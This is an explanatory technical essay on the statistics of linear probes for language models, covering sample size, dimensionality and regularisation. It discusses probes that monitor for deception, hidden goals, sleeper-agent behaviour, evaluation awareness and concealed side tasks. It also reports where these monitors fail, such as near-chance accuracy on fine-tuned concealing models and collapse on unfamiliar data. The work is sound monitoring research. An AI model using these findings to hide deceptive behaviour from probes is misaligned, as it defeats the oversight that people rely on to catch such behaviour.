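# How sample size, dimensionality and regularisation shape the results of probing language models

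## What a probe measures and which choices lie behind its accuracy

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, or whether the model's own answer is a lie. The language model's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. The method comes from computational linguistics, where researchers in the mid-2010s trained classifiers on the vectors inside language and translation systems to find out how much grammar those vectors contained (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The usual probe is linear, which means it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector and compares the result with a threshold.

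Much of the current interest in probes comes from AI safety. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call them a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time, since they use activations the model has already computed and add almost no computation. Google uses probes against cyber-attack requests in public versions of Gemini, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A linear probe is also the first stage of the jailbreak defence that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built at Anthropic. Researchers also use probes as evidence about the models themselves. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looks for a direction inside an 80-layer model that separates tests from real use, and *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights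 Large Language Models* (2025) relies on probe scores for its claim that this awareness grows with model size. Related evidence has figured in release decisions. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and found modest increases in some misaligned behaviour. If a probe's score depends heavily on how it was trained and tested, some of these safeguards and claims are weaker than they look.

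### How an analyst builds a probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The length of this vector, d, depends on the model's architecture. It is 3,584 for the 7-billion-parameter model that Wu and Wei probed and about 5,100 for common 13-billion-parameter models.

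The analyst starts with n labelled texts, for example with y = 1 for deceptive texts and y = 0 for honest ones. They run the model on each text and record an activation x, often at the last token and at a layer near the middle of the model. Averaging over tokens is a common alternative. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, averaged over every token of the model's answer except the last five, so that the probe could not just detect whether the finished sentence was true. The analyst then fits a classifier that predicts y from x and tests it on texts not used for fitting.

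The standard linear classifier is logistic regression. It has one coefficient for each of the d dimensions, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. For an activation x it gives a probability

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The sum runs over the n training examples, and the expression in square brackets penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose w · x + b is 2, so that p = 0.88. The example's loss is then 0.13 if the true label is 1 and 2.13 if it is 0.

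The last term penalises large coefficients, where ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. λ is the regularisation strength, and a larger λ constrains the probe more. The effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations and on whether the loss is a sum or an average over examples, so a published value means little without these details. Natarajan and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best, but only after rescaling every dimension to zero mean and unit variance.

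Logistic regression is one of several ways to fit a probe. A mean-difference probe sets w to the average activation of one class minus the average of the other, which needs no optimisation and no λ. A maximum-margin probe uses the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest training examples. Some researchers train small neural networks as probes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains that smaller probes have traditionally been preferred because the purpose is to measure how easy a label is to decode from the activations, and a large probe may learn the task by itself.

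Published values of n vary widely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) takes its probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts (n = 32). Natarajan and colleagues trained on datasets of about 200 facts each. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts for *Telling FIBS* (2026), and Wu and Wei varied the number of labels from 32 to a million. With d at 3,584, Wu and Wei's ratio n/d rises from 0.009, or 112 coefficients per training example, to 279 examples per coefficient, so fitting the same formula is a quite different statistical problem at each end of their range.

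### Held-out data and the score

A probe with thousands of coefficients can fit a small training set whether or not the activations contain anything of interest, so a high score on the training examples is little evidence that they do. Analysts therefore divide their labelled texts into three sets. They fit w and b on the training set and use the validation set to compare options for λ, the layer, the threshold and similar choices. They report the score on the test set, which should not influence any earlier decision. Kramár and colleagues kept each prompt in only one set. They also drew their test data from different distributions than the rest. For example, attacks hidden in very long inputs occur only in the test set.

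Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe puts on the correct side of its threshold. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5 even when one class is much larger. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if a probe gives three deceptive answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six deceptive–honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Accuracy on the same five answers is 60% with a threshold of 0.5 and 80% with one of 0.3.

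A working monitor needs a threshold, and a high AUROC does not provide one. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which a probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. It found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

### What a high score supports

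Researchers draw three conclusions from a high held-out score, and each needs more evidence than the last.

The most modest claim a probe's accuracy can support is that a linear classifier can decode the label from these activations. A held-out score well above a suitable baseline is enough to show this. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on the score one would get by always guessing the most common label, probing a randomised copy of the model, or training the same probe on random labels (a control task). A baseline that uses only the words of the text is also useful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained maximum-margin probes to tell malicious requests from benign ones and got above 98% accuracy when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. A simple classifier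 that counted words and short phrases, with no language model involved, exceeded 95% on most of the same dataset combinations, so the label was nearly as decodable from the wording as from the activations.

A stronger conclusion is that the model represents the property itself, rather than something that accompanied the label in the training texts. To support it, an analyst has to vary the two independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested, by rewriting ordinary user prompts in benchmark formats such as multiple choice. A probe with standard training classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests, whereas rewriting prompts in an academic tone made almost no difference, so the probe had learned to detect format. Training on paired examples instead reduced this error to 7.2% at the same layer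 of the same model.

Even a probe that passes such a check does not show whether the model uses the information. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, since the probe and the model are trained separately and a layer may carry information that no later layer uses. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), linear probes recovered a strong signal for test versus deployment, yet adding the corresponding direction at a single layer barely changed the behaviour of three models. This is weak evidence that the models ignore the signal, because they may hold the same information at several layers, and the experimenters later intervened at many layers at once. The result does show that decodability alone is a poor guide to whether information influences behaviour.

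The hardest conclusion to support is that the probe will work as a monitor on new data. The harmful-request probes of Wang and colleagues were between 0% and 30.5% accurate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests absent from training. Cooney and colleagues found a similar fall in accuracy when detecting lies. They tested two activation probes and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities, first on models that were prompted to lie and then on models that were fine-tuned to conceal something. Median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on the prompted models and between 0.50 and 0.65 on the fine-tuned ones. They concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though such detectors might still be useful as one auditing tool among several.

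There is also evidence that probes can transfer to settings quite unlike most of their training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes mostly on artificial conversations and tested them on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent pursues a hidden side task while doing its assigned work. Their strongest probe, a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text-based monitor without access to the agent's reasoning.

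A monitor can work even if the model does not represent the property in question, as long as it detects a correlate that keeps occurring alongside the harm. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* about "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. A mean-difference probe reached an AUROC above 0.99 on these models, and its training prompts could be as generic as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. Such a result can justify using a detector without explaining the mechanism, but it does not guarantee that the next model's hidden behaviour will leave the same trace.

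### What a low score supports

Researchers also read low scores as a sign that the information is absent. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper's claim that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, and recent results support their view.

Wu and Wei found that probes trained on few labels scored near chance on every model, which reflects the probes' learning curves more than the models themselves. On the smallest model they tested, which has half a billion parameters, the all-layer probe they adapted from Cunningham and colleagues rose from near chance at 32 labels to an AUROC of 0.82 at a million. An analyst who stopped at 32 labels might have concluded that the model contained no information about which statements were true.

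A mismatch between training and test data can have the same effect. Natarajan and colleagues applied a standard deception probe to ten datasets it had not been trained on and got a mean AUROC of 0.689. Probes trained directly on those datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations contained the distinction, but the transferred probe used the wrong direction. Something similar seems to have happened with concealed goals. Cooney and colleagues found that their probes fell towards chance, but Hollinsworth and colleagues later built highly effective probes for the same setting.

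### The analyst's choices

Belinkov writes a probe's performance as a function of four things: the model, the data that trained it, the probe, and the probe's own dataset. An analyst controls the last two, and can move the score a long way with them while the model stays exactly the same. The main choices are these:

- The number of labelled examples, n, can decide whether a probe stays near chance or finds a signal that was there all along.
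- The number of dimensions, d, falls from thousands to perhaps a few dozen if the analyst first applies principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most and may discard the one that carries the label.
- The regularisation strength, λ, affects how closely the probe follows its training examples and which of many possible directions it settles on.
- The probe family can reverse a ranking: on true and false statements with a 32-billion-parameter model, Wu and Wei's logistic regression was the better probe below about 9,100 labels and their all-layer probe was better above.
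- The layer is often the winner of a large contest, as in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, where the experimenters trained 480 probes (six datasets at each of 80 layers) and kept the best for each dataset.
- Pairing each positive example with a near-identical negative one removes cues that would otherwise give the label away, such as the benchmark format that fooled the test-detection probe.
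- The split determines whether test examples resemble the training examples, which for Wang and colleagues was the difference between 98% accuracy and almost none.

Natarajan and colleagues compared how much some of these choices matter. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive, the facts it then stated, the layer, and the tokens the probe used. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. The Gemma figure for layers probably understates their importance, because the comparison covered only three. The training sets were all roughly the same size, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of sample size.

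## Why almost any labelling can be separated when dimensions outnumber examples

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly fit a few thousand training examples however they are labelled. This is due to geometry and has little to do with the language model. As a result, training accuracy is uninformative for most probes, and in one common situation held-out accuracy can be uninformative too.

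### Cover's counting theorem

Take n activations in d dimensions and give each a label of 1 or 0. There are 2^n ways to do this. A labelling is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the 1s on one side and all the 0s on the other. Thomas Cover's counting theorem gives the share of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

share = 2^(1−n) × Σ C(n−1, k), with k running from 0 to d−1.

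Here C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n−1. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, set out the result before the 1965 paper usually cited for it, and credited earlier proofs going back to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. The theorem requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. Points drawn from a continuous distribution almost always satisfy this condition.

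Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation that adds one point at a time. Write N(n, d) for the number of separable labellings, and start from any one of them. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so N(n, d−1) of the old labellings count twice. Therefore

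N(n+1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d−1).

A single point has two labellings, both separable. Repeating the step from there gives N(n, d) = 2 Σ C(n−1, k), and dividing by 2^n gives the share of labellings that are separable. For example, three points in a plane have 6 separable labellings out of 8, and four points have 8 out of 16.

The share of separable labellings is also the probability of getting at most d−1 heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. If n ≤ d, there are at most d−1 tosses, so the share is 1. If n = 2d, there are 2d−1 tosses, and getting at most d−1 heads means getting fewer heads than tails. The number of tosses is odd, so there are no ties, and fewer heads is as likely as fewer tails. The share is therefore 1/2.

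In high dimensions, the share of labellings that can be separated falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0% over a narrow range of sample sizes. With d = 5,120 dimensions, it is 99% at n = 10,000 examples and 0.6% at n = 10,500.

Most probes also have an intercept, the offset b, so the hyperplane need not pass through the origin. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that this is equivalent to adding one dimension. Every labelling is then separable up to n = d+1, and half are separable at n = 2d+2. Some labellings first become inseparable at n = d+2. In a plane, for example, no line separates the four corners of a square by label when diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

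### A truth probe on LLaMA-2-13B

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-2 models to tell true statements from false ones. One of their training sets combined statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" with the same statements negated. They trained on a random 80% of these, about 2,400 statements. The 13-billion-parameter model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so the ratio of examples to dimensions, n/d, is about 0.47.

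A vector w fits a labelling of these statements if w · x is 1 on every statement labelled true and −1 on every statement labelled false. Finding w means solving 2,400 linear equations in 5,120 unknowns. If the activations are linearly independent, a solution exists for each of the roughly 10^722 possible labellings, and the solutions for any one labelling form a space of 2,720 dimensions. Marks and Tegmark centred their data, which makes the training activations sum to zero, and used no intercept. Together, these choices rule out only the two labellings in which every statement has the same label.

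A probe could therefore have reached 100% training accuracy whatever the model represented, even if the labels had been assigned at random. The same is true for Marks and Tegmark's dataset of number comparisons ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y"), which has 3,168 training statements. Marks and Tegmark relied on other evidence. For example, their probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, which would not happen if the probes had only fitted arbitrary labels.

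Training accuracy becomes informative once n is well above 2d, because random labels are then almost never separable. Wu and Wei's largest training sets are far beyond this point, but most published truth and deception probes are trained on far fewer than 2d examples.

### When logistic regression has no finite solution

When the training data are separable, logistic regression has no best finite w unless it includes a penalty (λ > 0). Suppose w puts every training example on the correct side. Without a penalty, doubling w leaves the hyperplane where it was but makes every prediction more confident, so the loss falls. If every example has a score of 1 in the correct direction, the average loss is 0.31. Multiplying w by 5 reduces it to 0.007, and by 10 to 0.00005. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so the coefficients that the software returns depend on when it stopped.

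Cover's theorem shows when this happens for random labels. Real labels depend on the activations, which makes separation easier. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out how much easier. They assumed that activations follow a Gaussian distribution and that the probability of label 1 is σ(β₀ + x · β), the logistic formula itself with some true coefficients β. The signal strength γ is the standard deviation of x · β, and a larger γ means that the activation determines the label more reliably. With balanced classes (β₀ = 0), the critical value of d/n is

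h(γ) = min over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²].

Z is a standard Gaussian variable. V is independent of Z and equals the standardised value of x · β, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the label. The subscript + sets negative values to zero. The phase transition occurs at d/n = h(γ). As n and d grow together, the probability that a finite solution exists tends to 0 if d/n is above this threshold and to 1 if it is below.

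With no signal, h = 1/2, which gives Cover's threshold of n = 2d. As the signal grows, h falls towards zero. At γ = 5, where the best possible linear rule classifies about 89% of examples correctly, solving the formula numerically gives h ≈ 0.185. With d = 5,120, the training set then stays separable up to about 28,000 examples, compared with about 10,000 for random labels.

Unequal classes have a similar effect. If 90% of labels are 1 and the activations carry no information about them, the threshold for d/n is 0.255. Candès and Sur checked this in simulations with n = 4,000. A finite solution existed in every trial with d/n below 0.24 and in none above 0.28.

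These results describe a limit in which n and d go to infinity while the signal stays fixed. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2026; first released in 2024) gives guarantees for finite samples. It keeps the Gaussian and logistic assumptions and shows that the number of examples needed for a finite solution is proportional to the signal strength times d. The constants are too loose to give a usable number for a particular probe, but the scaling is exact in both directions. A finite solution is very likely with far more examples than this and very unlikely with far fewer.

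They also describe an intermediate range, in which n is much larger than d but much smaller than signal strength times d. The training data are usually separable there, but the true direction typically misclassifies some training examples. The hyperplane that separates the training data differs from the true direction because it uses the spare dimensions to fit the noisy labels.

Kuchelmeister (2024) proves related bounds in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* and restates one that does not require Gaussian data. If the best linear rule misclassifies at least a fraction 3d/n of examples, the training set is separable with probability below 2^(−d). For d = 5,120 and a best error rate of 5%, this bound applies from about 307,000 examples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the data may stop being separable at a much smaller n. If the property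 is perfectly linearly decodable, however, the best error rate is zero and the training data are separable at any n. An unregularised probe may therefore have no finite solution on the cleanest truth datasets.

### What high dimension does to held-out accuracy

It is tempting to conclude that a probe with n < d must have an inflated test score. That does not follow.

Suppose an independent toss of a fair coin decides each label in the training and test sets. The probe fits the training set perfectly, but the training data contain no information about the test labels, so its probability of getting each test label right is exactly 1/2, regardless of the number of dimensions. On 600 test statements, about 95% of such probes would score between 46% and 54%. High dimension alone therefore does not inflate the test score if the examples are independent and the test set played no part in earlier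 choices.

The pattern-recognition site 37steps describes a related misreading of Cover's theorem. Its author taught students for 25 years that the theorem was a reason to avoid spaces with many dimensions relative to the sample size, but stopped because too many classifiers worked well in such spaces. The mathematics was right, but it gives every labelling equal weight, whereas real labels are not random because similar objects tend to share a label.

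High dimension leaves the separating direction undetermined. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that fit the training set can put it in either class. For a random separable labelling in high dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous until n reaches 2d. After that, the ambiguous share is about 1/(n/d − 1), or a half at n = 3d and a ninth at n = 10d.

The LLaMA-2-13B example is more extreme because the training and test statements about cities together number about 3,000, still fewer than the dimensions. Some directions therefore classify every training and test statement correctly, while others classify every training statement correctly and every test statement wrongly. Both kinds fit the training labels equally well, so which one the probe learns depends on the fitting procedure, largely through λ and the choice of probe family.

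The direction is also noisy, and a mean-difference probe makes the amount easy to calculate. Assume that activations vary independently by one unit in every dimension, that the classes are equal in size, and that their true means are Δ apart. The error in the estimated difference has a squared length of about 4d/n, so the cosine of the angle between the fitted and true directions is about

Δ / √(Δ² + 4d/n).

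With Δ = 3, d = 5,120 and n = 2,400, the cosine between the probe's direction and the true direction is 0.72, an angle of 44 degrees. Accuracy falls from the 93% that the true direction would achieve to about 86%. Two probes trained on separate samples of this size would be 59 degrees apart. High dimension thus lowers held-out accuracy and makes the probe's direction a poor guide to how the model represents the property.

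Marks and Tegmark found that probe directions with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their effect on a model's output. They shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along each probe's direction and measured the change in the model's true/false judgements of Spanish vocabulary statements, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as confidently true. For probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the mean-difference direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction 0.33, although both classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. Accuracy therefore did not identify the direction that the model uses. Marks and Tegmark attribute the gap to logistic regression tilting its direction to avoid interference from other features, so sampling noise may not be the main reason.

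Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, show that even when a finite solution exists, unregularised logistic regression coefficients are too large on average and vary more than textbook formulas predict, unless d is negligible compared with n. A probe with inflated coefficients gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which matters if a monitor uses them without adjustment.

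### Effective dimension

Many coordinates of real activations are correlated, so most of the variation lies in far fewer than d directions. This doesn't lower the separability threshold for a probe without a penalty because, as Candès and Sur point out, any invertible linear transformation of the activations turns a separating hyperplane into another separating hyperplane. A direction in which activations barely vary is as useful for separation as any other, since the probe can give it a huge coefficient. Only exact dependence reduces d in Cover's formula. If all activations lie in a subspace of r dimensions, r replaces d.

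Correlation matters once large coefficients have a cost. To change the score by one unit along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probe needs a coefficient of 10, which adds 100λ to the loss. Along a direction with a standard deviation of 3.2, it needs a coefficient of about 0.3 and pays about 0.1λ. A regularised probe therefore makes little use of the quiet directions. For a probe fitted by least squares, with an average loss plus λ‖w‖², the standard measure of this is

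d_eff = Σ s_j / (s_j + λ),

where s_j is the variance of the activations along their j-th principal direction. A direction with a variance far above λ counts as almost one dimension and a direction with a variance far below λ as almost none.

Suppose that 100 of 5,120 directions have a variance of 10 and the rest have a variance of 0.01. Raising λ from 0 to 1 then reduces the effective dimension from 5,120 to about 141. If the noise in the earlier mean-difference example were spread over 141 dimensions instead of 5,120, the angle to the true direction would shrink from 44 degrees to about 9. This helps explain why probes often work when n is well below d, because n may still be well above the effective dimension.

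A separation is also more impressive when the effective dimension is low. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate along the two directions of greatest variance, which they computed without using the labels. A hyperplane in 5,120 dimensions can separate any labelling of 2,400 points, but a line in a plane can separate only about one in 10^716 labellings. Even a slightly imperfect separation in two dimensions is therefore strong evidence that the labels correspond to something prominent in the activations.

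### How clusters of sources can inflate a held-out score

The argument that random labels give chance accuracy assumed that a fresh coin toss decided each test label. Probing datasets often break this assumption, because their examples come in groups from the same dataset, template or instruction. What follows is an inference from Cover's theorem, not a finding of Cover's or of any other work named here. It needs four assumptions:

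- All examples from one source have the same label.
- The activations from each source form a cluster that is tight compared with the distances between clusters.
- The k cluster centres are in general position, and k ≤ d+1.
- The training and test sets contain examples from the same sources.

By the intercept version of the theorem, a hyperplane can separate the k centres under any of their 2^k labellings. If the clusters are tight enough, every example, including the held-out ones, lies on the same side as its cluster's centre. A probe that finds such a hyperplane classifies almost every test example correctly, even if the sources were labelled deceptive or honest at random.

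Consider eight sources with 375 examples each, in 5,120 dimensions. If each example is labelled by coin toss, a probe trained on a random 80% of them will score about 50% on the rest. If each source is labelled by coin toss instead, so that all its examples share a label, the probe can score close to 100% on the held-out examples, but it would score 50% on average on examples from a ninth source labelled the same way. Adding examples from the same eight sources does not help. With 100,000 from each, n/d is 156 and a random labelling of individual examples would be inseparable, but a labelling by source would still require separating only eight clusters. The effective sample size for the source-level label is therefore closer to eight than to 800,000.

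The more clusters there are, the tighter they must be. If all k centres are a distance D apart and half carry each label, the best hyperplane is D/√(2k) from every centre, which is D/4 for eight clusters and D/10 for fifty. Only the spread perpendicular to the hyperplane matters, and in high dimensions this can be much smaller than the overall width of a cluster. Even so, the argument weakens as the number of clusters grows or as they overlap.

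Language models produce such clusters. When Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the last word of a statement rather than at the full stop, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether they were true or false. In LLaMA-2-7B, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". These clusters could have predicted the truth label if, for example, most statements about China had been true. Marks and Tegmark prevented this by sampling countries for false statements at the same frequencies as in true ones, so each cluster contained both labels and the first assumption failed.

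Many safety datasets lack this protection. If all the evaluation prompts come from benchmarks and all the ordinary prompts from chat logs, a probe for evaluation awareness may learn to distinguish the sources instead. This could explain why the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' harmful-request probes collapsed on an unfamiliar dataset, although other differences between the datasets could too. A direct check is to assign random labels to whole sources, retrain the probe and see whether held-out accuracy stays high.

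A low effective dimension protects a probe against noise but gives little protection here. Every labelling of eight cluster centres in general position is separable in only seven dimensions, and differences between sources are often among the largest in the data.

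## How regularisation decides which direction a probe finds

When many hyperplanes fit the training labels equally well, the penalty in logistic regression determines which one the probe finds. If the penalty strength λ is very large, the probe finds the mean-difference direction. As λ approaches zero on separable data, the probe's direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. These two directions can differ greatly, and which one classifies better depends on how the dimensions correlate and how many examples are available to learn those correlations.

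### The two ends of the scale

Take two classes of equal size with average activations m₊ and m₋, and the averaged logistic loss plus λ‖w‖². At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

2λw = (1/n) Σ (y − p) x.

A very large λ keeps w close to zero, and every predicted probability p is then close to 1/2. The factor y − p is about +1/2 for positive examples and −1/2 for negative ones. Each class supplies half of the examples, so the right-hand side is (m₊ − m₋)/4 and

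w ≈ (m₊ − m₋) / (8λ).

Some papers write the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖², which gives (m₊ − m₋)/(4λ). In both versions, w gets shorter as λ grows, and its direction approaches that of the mean difference. AUROC depends only on the direction, so a heavily penalised probe can rank examples very well even when all its probabilities are near 0.5. Unequal class sizes don't change the limiting direction, as long as the penalty excludes the offset b.

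When the training data is separable, w grows without limit as λ falls towards zero. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2003) proved that its direction tends to the maximum-margin direction. The core of the proof compares two directions of length 1 that both separate the training set. Suppose the margin, the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training example, is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second. An example with a large score s on the correct side adds about e^(−s) to the total loss. If we multiply both directions by t, the first direction's loss is therefore at most n·e^(−0.5t), while the second's is at least about e^(−0.4t). With n = 2,400 training examples, the first loss is certain to be smaller once t exceeds ln(2,400)/0.1, or about 78. In the same way, the maximum-margin direction has a lower loss than any other given direction once t is large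 enough.

In this limit, only the training examples nearest the boundary determine the direction, whereas the mean difference weights every example in a class equally. Rosset and colleagues left open whether the maximum-margin direction predicts well. They noted that statistical intuition favours keeping some penalty, but that maximising the margin often works reasonably well in practice.

### What the mean difference misses

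In a two-dimensional example, the activations form two Gaussian classes of equal size whose means differ by (1, 0). Within each class, both dimensions have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9.

The mean-difference probe uses only the first dimension. The class means are one standard deviation apart in that dimension, so a threshold halfway between them classifies 69% of examples correctly. The second dimension has the same average in both classes, but it shares most of the first dimension's noise. Subtracting 0.9 times the second dimension from the first therefore cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the difference in means at 1. The means are then 2.3 standard deviations apart, and accuracy rises to 87%, the highest any classifier can achieve on these data.

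The general formula for this optimal direction is Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Statisticians call it Fisher's linear discriminant, and a probe that uses it is a covariance-adjusted probe. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, logistic regression with ample data and no penalty finds the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect this probe to the mean difference with the family

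w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₊ − m₋),

where I is the identity matrix. This λ is not numerically the same as the one in logistic regression, but it plays the same role. Applied to the two-dimensional example, the formula gives:

| λ | Direction | Angle from the mean difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 87% |
| 0.1 | (1.1, −0.9) | 39° | 87% |
| 1 | (2, −0.9) | 24° | 79% |
| 10 | (11, −0.9) | 5° | 71% |
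| infinite | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% |

### Why few examples can reverse the ranking

The optimal probe in this example uses the true covariance, which in practice an analyst has to estimate. With d = 5,120, the covariance matrix has about 13 million distinct entries.

The cost is easy to see if the two informative dimensions sit among thousands of others that contain only independent noise. For Gaussian classes and large d, a standard approximation for the accuracy of the covariance-adjusted probe is

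Φ( D² √(1 − d/n) / (2√(D² + 4d/n)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and D is the distance between the means after the optimal adjustment, here 2.3. The factor √(1 − d/n) is the price of estimating the covariance. The mean-difference probe doesn't pay it, and its accuracy is Φ(1/(2√(1 + 4d/n))).

| n/d | Mean difference | Covariance-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 87% |
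| 10 | 66% | 85% |
| 2 | 61% | 76% |
| 1.05 | 59% | 58% |

The ranking of the two probes reverses at about n = 1.07d, even though the correlation is 0.9 at every sample size. When the noise has no useful correlations, adjusting for covariance only lowers accuracy. For example, if the means are 3 apart and the noise is independent with unit variance in every dimension, the mean-difference probe gets 91% at n = 2d and the covariance-adjusted probe gets 83%.

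When n is smaller than d, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. With n = 2,400 and d = 5,120, the estimated variance is zero in at least 2,722 directions, although the model's activations do vary along them. Sadeghi and Becker point out that, as λ goes to zero, the family then approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the variation seen within the training classes, instead of Fisher's discriminant. Along that direction, all training examples in a class get exactly the same score, even if the labels are arbitrary.

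Two theoretical results also support the mean-difference direction under some conditions. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) derives error bounds under which the averaging estimator, in effect a mean-difference probe, beats both ridge and interpolating estimators when no small group of directions dominates the covariance. (Ridge estimators penalise ‖w‖².) *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier finding that, for two balanced Gaussian clouds, the best ridge penalty is infinite at every ratio n/d. Strongly correlated activations don't meet these conditions, as the two-dimensional example shows.

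On real activations, the mean-difference probe sometimes does better than logistic regression for a different reason. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the two on medical questions written in several styles. Their AUROCs were similar in every style but one, where the mean-difference probe's was higher in all four models, by 0.07 on average. Both probes had the same training data, so a plausible explanation is that correlations useful in training no longer held in that style.

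### Settings that change λ unnoticed

Multiplying all activations by 10 makes a given λ behave as if it were 100 times smaller. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Adding λ = 1 to the covariance would therefore bring the probe's direction close to the difference between class means in Llama but barely change the covariance in Gemma. They report λ as a multiple of the average variance to make it comparable across models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) instead adds a fixed 10⁻⁶ to the covariance. On a Llama model with an average variance of 0.01, this is one ten-thousandth of the variance, which does little to stabilise the estimate when n is small.

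Standardising each dimension to unit variance makes the penalty's effect independent of the activations' overall scale, but it also changes the direction the probe approaches as the penalty grows. In standardised coordinates, the mean difference in dimension j is the original difference divided by that dimension's standard deviation, s_j. Converting the coefficient back to the original coordinates divides by s_j again, so the limiting direction is the original mean difference with each entry divided by s_j². If two dimensions have the same mean difference and standard deviations of 1 and 10, the ordinary mean difference weights them equally, whereas the strongly penalised standardised probe gives the first 100 times the weight of the second.

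Sample size can change the penalty too. The widely used Python library scikit-learn minimises C times the *summed* loss plus ½‖w‖², where C is a parameter set by the user. Dividing by Cn gives the averaged loss plus λ‖w‖², with λ = 1/(2Cn). At the default C = 1, λ is 0.005 with 100 examples and 0.00005 with 10,000. An analyst who plots accuracy against n at a fixed C is therefore changing both the sample size and λ. The effect of a published λ also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses λ = 10 on standardised activations, copying an earlier deception probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. With 1,000 examples, λ = 10 with a summed loss is equivalent to λ = 0.01 with an averaged loss.

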